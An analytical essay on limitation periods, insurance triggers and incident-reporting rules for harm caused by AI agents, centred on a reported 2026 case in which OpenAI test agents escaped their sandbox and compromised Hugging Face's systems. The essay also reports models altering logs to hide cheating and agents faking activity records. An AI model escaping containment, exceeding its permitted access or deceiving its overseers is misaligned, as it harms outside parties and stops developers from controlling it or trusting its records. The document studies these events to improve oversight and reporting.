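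The best argument for the old rule is that companies shouldn't have to answer claims so old that the evidence has gone. New Law Journal describes limitation law as a balance between the company's interest in avoiding such claims and the claimant's interests. The argument is weaker for AI agents, because the company that operates an agent often decides how long to keep its logs. If the billing company deletes them after 30 days, it has little ground to object three years later that the evidence is gone.

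Lord Reid also restated the rule that later injury from the same wrongful act doesn't create a new claim, which could matter for agents. Suppose the billing agent entered the wrong price once, in January 2026, and an ordinary program repeated it every month. The company could argue that the other 35 overcharges were consequences of a single mistake, so the whole claim expired in January 2029. That argument fails if the agent recalculated the bill each month. The invoices would look the same in both cases, so a court would need the logs to tell which happened. Even for a single mistake, a court would probably reject the argument, because the company owed the customer a correct bill every month.

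#### What a customer should have noticed

Discovery rules usually count what a claimant should have known as well as what they did know, much as some reporting laws impute knowledge to companies. If a reasonable customer checks every bill within a week, the time to claim for the January and February 2026 charges ran out before 15 March 2029, and the customer recovers €3,400. If a reasonable customer checks only once a year, when preparing the annual accounts, all 36 charges are in time.

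The customer may also have an agent that pays the bills. That agent would have received all 36 invoices and may have had the contract price on file, so the company could argue that the customer had the facts from the beginning. A court might answer that customers buy payment agents so they don't have to read the invoices themselves. But if such agents routinely compare bills with contracts, customers will find it harder to explain why theirs didn't.

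### Separate acts and continuing wrongs

The US Supreme Court distinguished repeated acts from a continuing wrong in *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002). Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the railway company Amtrak, complained that he had faced unfair discipline and a racially hostile workplace throughout his employment. Federal law gave him 300 days to file a charge with the government, and he filed on 27 February 1995. Amtrak argued that he was too late to sue over anything that happened before 3 May 1994.

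All nine justices agreed with Amtrak about separate acts, such as a dismissal or a refusal to promote. Each act has its own time limit for filing a claim, and an employee can't make a late claim timely by connecting the old act to a recent one. The employee can still use the old act as background evidence.

The justices held, five to four, that a hostile workplace consists of many acts that together form one unlawful practice, though a single insult may not be unlawful by itself. The charge is therefore on time if any contributing act happened within the 300 days, and the employee can recover for the whole period of hostility.

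In one of the Court's two examples, hostile acts continue from day 1 to day 400. In the other, they stop on day 100 and one more occurs on day 401. An employee who files on day 401 can recover for the first 100 days in both cases, as long as the last act belongs to the same pattern. If the last act is unrelated, or if the employer did something in between that ended the pattern, the last act doesn't allow the employee to recover for the earlier ones.

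*Morgan* interprets one employment statute, but its distinction between separate acts and a continuing wrong works well for agents. Each €100 overcharge is wrongful on its own, so the customer's claim resembles a series of separate acts and is worth €3,400. If a debt-collection agent sends someone ten polite messages a day for 400 days, no single message is unlawful, but together they amount to harassment. The continuing-wrong rule fits this case better, because counting each message separately would leave the person with no claim.

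The Court's exception for intervening action would matter when a provider changes its agent. Suppose the provider replaces the model on day 100 after a complaint, and the messages stop. On day 401 a fault in the new model starts them again. The provider could argue that replacing the model ended the first episode, so the person is too late to recover for it. This argument would be much weaker if the provider had paused the agent and restarted it unchanged.

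A drawback of the continuing-wrong rule is that someone who recognises the harassment on day 100 can wait and still claim for all of it. The Court accepted this for hostile workplaces, but noted that an employer can object if an unreasonable delay has harmed its defence. An agent's operator could make the same objection if it had deleted logs as a matter of routine while the claimant waited.

### Injury that builds up at work

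California's Labor Code sets a single date for workers' injuries that develop gradually from repeated physical or mental strain. The injury dates from when the worker has first suffered a disability and knows, or should know, that work caused it.

Suppose an agent sets the pace in a warehouse and assigns a packer a little more lifting every week. Her back begins to hurt in November 2027. She first misses work on 6 March 2028, and on 22 May a doctor tells her that the job caused the injury. The legal date of injury is 22 May 2028, unless she should have realised the cause earlier. She normally has one year from that date to file a claim.

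California holds liable the companies that employed a worker in a harmful job during the year before the date of injury or the date of her last exposure, whichever came first, so nobody has to work out how much damage each earlier employer did.

A similar rule would suit harm from a succession of agents. Suppose a company uses three providers' agents over six years, and together they gradually corrupt a customer's records. The customer's time to sue could start when it discovers the damage, and whoever supplied the agent in the last year could be liable. This would be simple, but it could make the last provider pay for errors that mostly predate its agent. California's employers can bear that kind of unfairness more easily because they must carry insurance, which providers of AI agents may not have.

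### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on defective products and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products released after that date, and the old directive covered only those released before it, so neither covered products released on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

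A person can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for professional purposes. According to the directive's recitals, which set out its reasons, purely financial loss doesn't qualify. The overcharged customer and the founders whose agents deleted their business databases would therefore have to rely on contract law or some other national rule.

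The recitals also cover deleted data that can be recovered. If an agent deletes a family's photographs and the family can restore them from a backup at no cost, the deletion doesn't automatically count as a material loss. If the family has to pay for the recovery, it can claim the cost.

#### Three years from knowledge

An injured person has three years to sue, starting on the day when that person knew, or should have known, about all of the following:

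- the damage
- the defect
- the identity of a company that is liable for it

The last condition is especially useful when several agents are involved. Someone may know that an agent damaged her home but need months to find out which company supplied the agent. The three years start only once she could reasonably have found out.

If the claimant makes a plausible case, the court can also order the provider to disclose relevant records. If the provider fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the provider can try to rebut this. A company that withheld the log showing when its agent made an error would therefore risk a presumption that its product was defective.

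#### The ten-year limit

A long-stop is a final deadline that applies even if the claimant never knew about the damage. Under the directive, it normally comes 10 years after the product reached the market. It extends to 25 years if the claimant couldn't sue in time because a personal injury was slow to appear.

Suppose a provider releases an agent that controls home heating on 1 March 2027. In January 2037 the agent switches off the heating in an empty house, and the pipes burst. The owner blames a power cut until 1 May 2038, when an engineer finds the real cause. She would have three years from that day to sue, but the long-stop passed on 1 March 2037, so she lost her claim before she knew she had one, as the steel dressers did. The 25-year limit doesn't help her because her loss is damage to property.

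If the provider substantially modified the agent in the meantime, a new 10-year period begins. According to the recitals, the modification can come from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. If it occurred on 1 June 2031, the long-stop moves to 1 June 2041, and the owner has until 1 May 2041 to sue.

Most updates won't have this effect. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it meets both of these conditions:

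- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee
- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk

A bug fix wouldn't meet these conditions. If the provider let a heating agent start buying energy contracts, that change would be more likely to meet them, provided it also created a new hazard. Changes from continued learning are harder to date, because an agent's behaviour may drift for months with no particular day on which it became a different product. A provider could also describe future learning so broadly in its first risk assessment that almost any change would count as "foreseen". Courts should treat a change as foreseen only if the assessment identified that kind of change.

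An ordinary update can still make the provider liable. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product, but not if it came from software within their control, including updates. However, an ordinary update doesn't restart the 10-year limit on claims, so if an update introduces a defect nine and a half years after release, an injured person has only six months to sue.

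### Agents that act by themselves

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). A company therefore can't argue that it isn't responsible for an action because its agent chose it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

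Defendants can still dispute whether their AI caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, which leaves room for an argument similar to the defence that the legislature abolished. DataTalks.Club's agent, for example, replaced a state file and then deleted the course platform. That harm was clearly foreseeable if a defendant need only have foreseen that a coding agent might delete something important. But if the defendant must have foreseen the exact sequence of events, almost nothing an agent does would be foreseeable. Courts should prefer the broader test, because the narrow one would bring back the abolished defence.

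A defendant may also present evidence that another person or company was at fault, which matters most in a delegation chain. In negligence law, a later act by somebody else generally ends the first party's responsibility only if the act was highly unusual or unforeseeable. If California law applied to the hotel's oven, Agent A's provider couldn't defend itself by arguing that A had acted autonomously when it misread the spending limit, but it could argue that the accounting service should have caught the error. Such errors are common and checkers sometimes miss them, so the missed check would probably reduce the provider's share of the damages without removing its liability.

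The provider would also have to blame the accounting service rather than agent B, because the statute refers to the fault of a "person or entity" and an agent is probably neither. Whichever step researchers identified as the failure, a court would still have to find that a company had built, supervised or used the agent carelessly.

The EU directive is more generous to the injured person. If a defective product and a third party's act both cause the damage, the manufacturer remains liable for all of it. When several companies are liable under the directive, the injured person can recover everything from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award, for example if she failed to install a safety update. (The oven itself falls outside the directive, since the hotel is a business that lost only money.)

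A later act can also create different deadlines for different companies. Suppose one provider's agent writes a faulty safety check in 2026, and another provider's agent relies on it in 2031 and injures someone. The time limit for a negligence claim against either company would normally start no earlier than the injury, so the injured person could still sue the first provider. But the time limit for a contract claim by the customer who bought the first provider's software could have started in 2026 and already expired.

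### Insurance triggers from asbestos

Many liability policies cover injury that happens during a particular year, a rule that is hard to apply to a disease that develops over decades, though easy to apply to a car crash. When asbestos manufacturers asked their insurers to pay, American courts had to decide what "happens" means. The event that activates a policy's coverage is called its trigger.

In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (D.C. Cir. 1981), a company that had made insulation containing asbestos between 1948 and 1972 faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. Four insurers had covered it at different times from 1961 to 1980, and each denied responsibility or accepted only part of it.

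| Trigger | Injury happens | Who argued for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | When the worker inhales the fibres | Hartford |
| Manifestation | When the disease becomes recognisable | Aetna, Liberty and Insurance Company of North America |
| Continuous | At every stage from inhalation to recognisable disease | Keene |

The court agreed with Keene. If exposure were the only trigger, a company that bought insurance after the exposure would have no cover for a disease that nobody could have known about. If manifestation were the only trigger, insurers could collect premiums for years and then stop offering cover once the danger became known. This had already happened with asbestos disease. Insurers stopped selling adequate cover for it from about 1976, by which time the risk was widely known, although thousands of people had yet to fall ill.

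Every insurer whose policy was triggered therefore owed Keene the full amount, up to the policy's limit, and the insurers could divide the cost among themselves. Hartford objected that Keene would benefit from insurance it had never bought, because some of the exposure occurred in years when Keene was uninsured. Judge Wald thought Keene should pay a share for those years. The majority considered this reasonable but found nothing in the policies that allowed it.

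The court also warned against borrowing a definition of "injury" from workers' compensation or limitation law, where the word serves a different purpose. An insurer and a court applying limitation law can therefore correctly date the same disease differently.

In *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Admiral Insurance Co.* (1995), the California Supreme Court considered pollution that had spread over many years. Admiral argued that only the insurer at the time of the first appreciable damage should be responsible. Cerillo's *Insurer's duty to defend gets some definition and refinement* reports that the court instead adopted a continuous trigger. Under this rule, any policy in force while the damage continued could apply, because the standard wording requires that damage occur during the policy period, not that it begin or become known then.

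*Montrose* also allowed cover for damage that was already under way when the policy began, as long as the policyholder's liability was still uncertain. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Montrose* says the decision forced insurers to make "significant policy modifications". Standard general liability policies now exclude continuing damage that the policyholder knew about before the policy started.

#### The overcharges under each trigger

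Suppose the billing company had a different insurer each year from 2026 to 2029, and each policy covered the losses customers suffered that year. The assumption about coverage is generous, because a general liability policy covers injury and property damage rather than billing errors, and insurers often refuse to reimburse a company for returning money it shouldn't have taken.

| Trigger | Who pays the customer's €3,600 |
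| --- | --- |
| Exposure, divided by time | The 2026, 2027 and 2028 insurers, €1,200 each |
| Manifestation | The 2029 insurer, all of it |
| Continuous, as in *Keene* | Any one of the four insurers, which can then seek contributions |
| Continuous, as in *Montrose* | Any one of the 2026, 2027 and 2028 insurers, which can then seek contributions |

Dividing the loss by year is best for the overcharges, because each one has an exact date and amount. The court in *Keene* needed a continuous trigger partly because nobody can say how much of a lung disease developed in a given year. A continuous trigger makes more sense when an agent's actions combine into a single injury that can't be divided by date, such as a user's gradual mental breakdown.

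The date the company learned of the problem can matter too. If one of its accountants noticed the overcharges in June 2027 and did nothing, the 2028 and 2029 insurers could refuse to pay under policies with the newer wording.

More money is at stake when the same error affects many customers. If 10,000 customers each lose €3,600, the company owes €36 million. Suppose each policy pays at most €5 million. Under *Keene*, a policyholder can collect only one policy's limit for each injury, so the company would collect €5 million if a court treated all the losses as one injury. In a 2012 case about a polluted waste site, summarised by Justia, the California Supreme Court let the policyholder add up the limits of successive policies. Under that rule, a company with three policies would collect €15 million.

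The number of claims can matter more than the trigger. If the company must pay the first €5,000 of every claim and no customer lost more than that, the insurers pay nothing when each customer counts as a separate claim. If the whole series counts as one claim, the company pays the first €5,000 and the insurers pay the rest up to their limits.

Professional liability and cyber policies often cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the injury happened, so the lawsuit of 15 March 2029 would fall to the 2029 insurer. However, many of these policies exclude wrongful acts from before a "retroactive date", and treat a series of related acts as happening when the first one did. If the 2029 policy's retroactive date is 1 January 2027, all 36 overcharges could lose cover because the first happened on 31 January 2026.

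### How insurers now treat AI

Until recently, most insurance policies covered some losses from AI because they didn't mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking. Lyons explains that insurers worry about AI because it can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims, and because they have few past losses to base prices on.

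In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) describes their scope in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

| Form | Excludes |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
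| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which CG 40 47 defines broadly enough to include any trained model that can write text or code. Most current agents use such a model, but it is unclear how direct the connection between the model and the harm must be. Suppose a warehouse's agent postpones a forklift's brake repair, and the forklift later hits a visitor. The insurer could blame the agent's schedule, and the warehouse could blame the brakes. Lyons expects many disputes about the scope of these exclusions. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

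It is hard to tell how many businesses have already lost cover. A lawyer quoted by Jergler in August said that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, which she thought meant they would adopt them soon. In September, a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. But by November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies. The market probably contains both policies that exclude AI and policies that don't mention it, so a company that changes insurer could have cover one year and none the next.

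In that situation, the choice of trigger decides whether the company has any cover. Suppose the billing company's 2026 and 2027 policies have no terms about AI, while its 2028 and 2029 policies exclude it. With an exposure trigger, the company recovers €2,400 of the customer's €3,600. With a manifestation trigger, it recovers nothing, because the customer discovered the problem in 2029. With *Keene*'s continuous trigger, either of the two earlier insurers owes the full €3,600.

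*Keene* gives policyholders a strong argument here, because the court refused to let insurers leave the market and so avoid liability for a process that had begun during their policies. The argument is weaker for the 2028 overcharges because they were new losses that the company could have prevented by repairing the agent, whereas an asbestos manufacturer could not remove fibres from a worker's lungs.

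Some companies are starting to sell cover for the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October. Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions and accept some of the remaining risk. Its monitoring could provide the records needed to date a loss, but Harbor would hold those records and have a financial stake in the date.

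## Reporting rules compared on the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Like Harbor, OpenAI held most of the records needed to date the damage and had a stake in the date. It has since published a detailed timeline, which makes the intrusion useful for comparing reporting rules. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates.

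| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to reach the internet without permission and fails |
| 26 May | By this date, agents have unauthorised internet access, and they make their first known change to an outside platform |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage in an internal service |
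| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes a public statement |

The agents obtained credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories.

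Published accounts give different start dates for the July events. OpenAI dates the start of "the relevant events" to 8 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, entered a system belonging to a customer of the hosting company Modal on 9 July, and first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July. A 15-day reporting period would end on 23, 24 or 26 July, depending on the start date.

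It is harder to decide whether the events in May belong to the same incident. The activity of 26 May came from unrelated research work, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting it with the intrusion. But some of the agents active in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while agents had unauthorised internet access, so the earlier access may have shaped their behaviour. If the May events count as a separate incident, the first deviation in the July incident comes weeks later.

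### A deadline from each of the seven moments

The table treats May and July as one incident and gives the developer 15 days from each moment.

| Clock starts at | Event | Start | Report due | Did OpenAI know at the time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First deviation | Failed attempt to reach the internet | 8 May | 23 May | Apparently only in hindsight |
| First outside effect | First change to an outside platform | 26 May | 10 June | In part |
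| Detection | Security alert | 27 June | 12 July | Yes, but not how serious it was |
| Point of no return | Last chance to stop the tests before the compromise | 11 July | 26 July | Only in hindsight |
| First damage | Compromise of Hugging Face | 11 July | 26 July | Only in hindsight |
| Awareness | Link between the agents and the intrusion | 20 July | 4 August | Yes |
| Determination | Finding that the event met a legal definition | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

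Some of these dates are disputable. According to OpenAI, agents first unexpectedly wrote a file to an internal service on 20 April, which would make the first deviation 18 days earlier. Detection could also be dated earlier, to around 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw some unauthorised internet access. The outage of 4 July was also damage, but only to OpenAI.

A report filed on 23 May would have reached a regulator three days before the agents are known to have gained internet access. The regulator could have asked OpenAI to look for similar attempts and check that its controls worked. But there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the attempt, so the deadline would have passed without a report.

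By 10 June, a month before the compromise, a regulator could have asked OpenAI to cut off the unauthorised access and find out which other agents had used it. OpenAI could have at least partly met this deadline, since some of its staff had seen what was happening.

A report filed on 12 July would have arrived on the second day of the compromise. It might still have been useful, because the agents didn't copy the private repositories until 13 July. A regulator that also heard from Hugging Face could perhaps have connected the two cases and told Hugging Face whose agents were in its systems.

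The public already knew about the intrusion by the 26 July and 4 August deadlines. A regulator could still have demanded records, checked the repairs and warned other developers, but it could no longer have protected Hugging Face. In the EU, the AI Office's enforcement powers include obtaining information and access to models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These powers began on 2 August, so 4 August was the only deadline in the table that fell after the Office could use them.

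The length of the reporting period matters as much as its starting point.

| Clock starts | 3 days | 5 days | 15 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June, first alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 11 July, first damage | 14 July | 16 July | 26 July |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Only the first two rows contain deadlines before the compromise, and in both rows the 15-day deadline falls after it. On 5 July, after the outage, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Under a three-day deadline, a report would have been due on the day the agents regained internet access.

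### Why California officials found the threshold unmet

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes the office as saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

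Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any such harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore examines the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer. It divides this kind into three elements and finds each one uncertain.

The first is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI has since reported that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating, and Mission Local has reported METR's finding that agents faked parts of their activity logs. The law's deception element is therefore easier to satisfy than it looked in July.

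The second element is that the deceptive behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes this kind of evaluation, which is probably too broad a reading. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, because OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company.

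The third element is the hardest to satisfy because the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. However, OpenAI itself described the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". The officials' conclusion is defensible, but it depends almost entirely on how they interpret this element.

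Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether an incident meets the elements, even though reports are meant to give the government that kind of information. The order of events supports their objection, because a developer that first had to establish deception and catastrophic risk could hardly have reported on 27 June or 5 July, when a report might have prevented harm.

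A shorter deadline doesn't solve this. Illinois's SB 315 will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from the start of 2027, like New York's RAISE Act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that both laws use essentially the same definition as California's, and that no known escape by AI agents has clearly met it.

### Why the intrusion was reportable in the EU

The case for Bastians and Herbosch's view that the AI Act required a report is good, but it has to overcome two doubts.

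Fischer and Presta argue that the harm from the intrusion may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it included no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so it is in a poor position to argue that it never had to report this kind of event.

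The other doubt is whether the reporting duty covers the models involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duty applies to models on the market, while the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was an internal prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test and affects real systems. The exemption should probably end at that point, because it makes sense only while the test is confined to the developer.

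If the Code's five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, the first report was due on 25 July. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as the first test of how the rules are enforced.

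OpenAI also filed a report about agents that had taken over a German wiki in the spring. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the Commission confirmed the filing in September without giving its date or legal basis. The Next Web adds that nothing was stolen and that such behaviour has no obvious reporting deadline if it causes no concrete harm. A rule that counts from the first damage would give the wiki incident no start date.

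### What GovAI recommends

GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, published Zaheed Kara's brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on 18 September 2026. The brief argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that developers report such incidents, that anyone investigates them independently or that other developers learn from them. Four of its recommendations would affect the dates in this case.

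The first is that reporting duties should cover near misses. The failed attempt of 8 May and the alert of 27 June could then each have required a report on its own. According to Hennis, the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to consider near misses when they reassess a model's risks, but does not require developers to report them. The AI Act does not mention near misses.

GovAI also wants the duties to cover training, evaluation and internal use. Every event before the intrusion happened in one of these settings. California has a limited duty of this kind. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Cal OES website). A summary for April to June could have mentioned the events in May. But a duty to summarise assessments is weak if the law sets no minimum standard for making them. Arnold and Llerena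 warn that such rules can encourage developers to assess less.

More reliable attribution, meaning a way to trace an agent's actions to the company running it, would have made OpenAI aware of its involvement sooner. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, without knowing its source. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the companies compared findings, and Hugging Face's included the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face could have traced the agents on 13 July, OpenAI's 15 days would have ended on 28 July instead of 4 August. A label that the agent controls would help little here, because an agent that is evading controls could remove it.

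GovAI's call to specify what data developers must preserve matters for all the early dates. When OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, it kept a copy of the storage before rebuilding. If it had wiped the service instead, investigators might never have found the first file from April or the first messages from May. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a duty to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but a company can comply only once it has recognised an incident, so ordinary logs need their own minimum retention period.

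The brief also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, access to study its agents' behaviour, but the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Mission Local reports that OpenAI also limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period leaves out the attempt of 8 May, the access that staff saw around 26 May and the detection of 19 July. Whoever chooses the start date of an incident can therefore also limit which mistakes an investigation finds.

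### Early warning, certainty, manipulation and volume

A good reporting rule gets a warning to a regulator in time, gives a date people can verify, leaves little room for manipulation and produces a manageable number of reports. No rule does all four well in this case.

| Clock starts at | Early warning | Certainty of the date | Room for manipulation | Number of reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
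| First deviation | Earliest, if anyone notices | Low | Moderate | Very high |
| First outside effect | Good, if anyone notices | Fairly high | Low | Moderate |
| Detection | Good with a short deadline | High | Moderate | High |
| Point of no return | Poor | Low | Moderate | Low |
| First damage | Poor | Fairly high | Low | Low |
| Awareness | Poor here | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Determination | Worst | High, once made | High | Lowest |

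Reporting from the first deviation would ideally give the best warning, but the date of that deviation keeps changing as investigators search older records. This rule would also produce far too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and each attempt could count as a deviation. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts produced 9.2 million automated flags. The EU unit responsible for enforcement has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Reporting every flag from that one search would give the unit about 250,000 reports per person.

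First outside effect and first damage are easier to verify, and hard to manipulate, because somebody other than the developer usually has records. For example, Hugging Face published its own timeline before OpenAI finished its investigation. But these records help only if the outsider notices what happened, and someone whose exposed account an agent uses may never find out.

Detection has the most exact date because alerts are timestamped, and it would have worked well here with a three-day deadline. But a developer could delay detection by installing fewer monitors, and its date depends on which signs count. The 15 days ended about a month before the compromise if the sighting around 26 May counts, or on 3 August if only the alert of 19 July counts.

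Rules that start the clock at awareness or determination let a company delay reporting while it investigates. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, then waited a month to tell the government. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The delay may not have been manipulation, but a rule that starts the clock only when an investigation ends would have allowed it.

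This case supports sending a simple warning first and a full report later, as Arnold and Llerena also suggest for urgent cases. Lawmakers would then not have to choose a single moment that is early enough to prevent damage and late enough for the facts to be certain enough to record.

### Wording for an early-warning trigger

A rule for the first notice could read:

> A developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours after any member of its staff learns that an AI agent has, without permission, reached a network closed to it, gained administrator rights, or changed something that belongs to another person. This applies during training, testing and internal use, even if nobody has suffered harm. The notice needs to contain only what the developer knows. A developer may report similar events together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

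The trigger excludes failed attempts, so the 8 May attempt would not have required a notice. The internet access that staff saw around 26 May would have required one by about 29 May, and the administrator-level control that responders found on 5 July would have required another by 8 July. It is less clear whether the 27 June alert would have required a notice, because that depends on whether the responders understood that the agents had reached systems closed to them. The last sentence of the wording follows a rule for grouped reports that act legal describes.

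A sceptic could answer that an earlier notice would have changed nothing. OpenAI's own staff investigated the alert on 27 June and decided not to stop the test. They knew the systems far better than any regulator, so an official who received a short notice would probably have accepted their judgement. Developers would also spend time on notices about events that harmed nobody. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 on related grounds, for building rules around demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms.

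Part of OpenAI's problem was that the signs had not reached the right people. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communications in early July, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A legal duty to notify would have given staff a reason to bring the May sighting to those leaders. The regulator could then have compared the notice of that sighting with the July notice and asked why agents were still getting past the controls. Nobody can show that this would have prevented the intrusion, but two short notices would have taken little work compared with rebuilding systems at two companies. The risks were also no longer hypothetical by then, since agents had already reached the internet and taken control of an internal service.

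The trigger could still produce too many notices if agents often gain small permissions by accident. A regulator could start by requiring notices for these three events, then move the least informative ones to a quarterly summary after a year.

### Wording for a damage date with a fallback

Any rule that dates harm from the first damage needs a fallback for cases where nobody knows when the damage began. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, which applies to EU financial firms, has one for measuring how long an incident lasted. A firm that can't determine when the incident occurred counts from detection. If it learns that the incident began before detection, it counts from the time recorded in its logs or other data, and if it can't verify those records, it estimates. This fallback does not determine when the reporting period starts.

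A version for AI agents could read:

> An incident begins when an AI agent first causes loss or injury to another person, or first exposes that person's confidential data. If the developer cannot establish that time, the incident begins at the earliest time any available record shows the loss, injury or exposure. If no record shows any of these, the incident begins when anyone first detected it. If the developer failed to keep records that the law required, the incident begins at the earliest time consistent with the remaining evidence. The reporting deadline runs from the developer's awareness, regardless of when the incident began.

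Based on the existing records, the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. If the earliest surviving record of exposed data were instead from 13 July, the incident would begin on that date. But if OpenAI had deleted logs that it had a duty to keep, the date would move back to 8 July, when the agents regained internet access and could have reached Hugging Face. Without this rule on missing records, a developer could make an incident look shorter by deleting its logs.

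The main weakness of this wording is that it leaves out the two months of warning signs before 11 July, the official start date. OpenAI linked its agents to the damage nine days after that date, but 73 days after the failed attempt on 8 May. Someone who read only the official start date would conclude that the developer had reacted fairly quickly to a sudden event.

That would be a serious problem if the form had only one date. With a separate field for the first deviation, the damage date can keep its narrower meaning. The failed attempt harmed nobody, and dating harm from 8 May would misstate how long intruders had access to Hugging Face's data, which is what matters most to the company. The wording also gives no start date for the German wiki if nobody suffered a loss. That is right for a record of harm, and the early-warning trigger would still have required a notice once OpenAI's staff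 learned of the takeover.

### Wording for a dated range

A developer often knows only that an incident began between two dates, and later evidence may move both. A rule more flexible than SB 53's single date could read:

> The first report must give the earliest and latest times the incident could have begun, with the evidence for each. If the developer finds evidence that changes either time, it must file a revised range within five working days. The regulator must keep every version. A revision does not change the deadline for the first report and is not an admission of fault.

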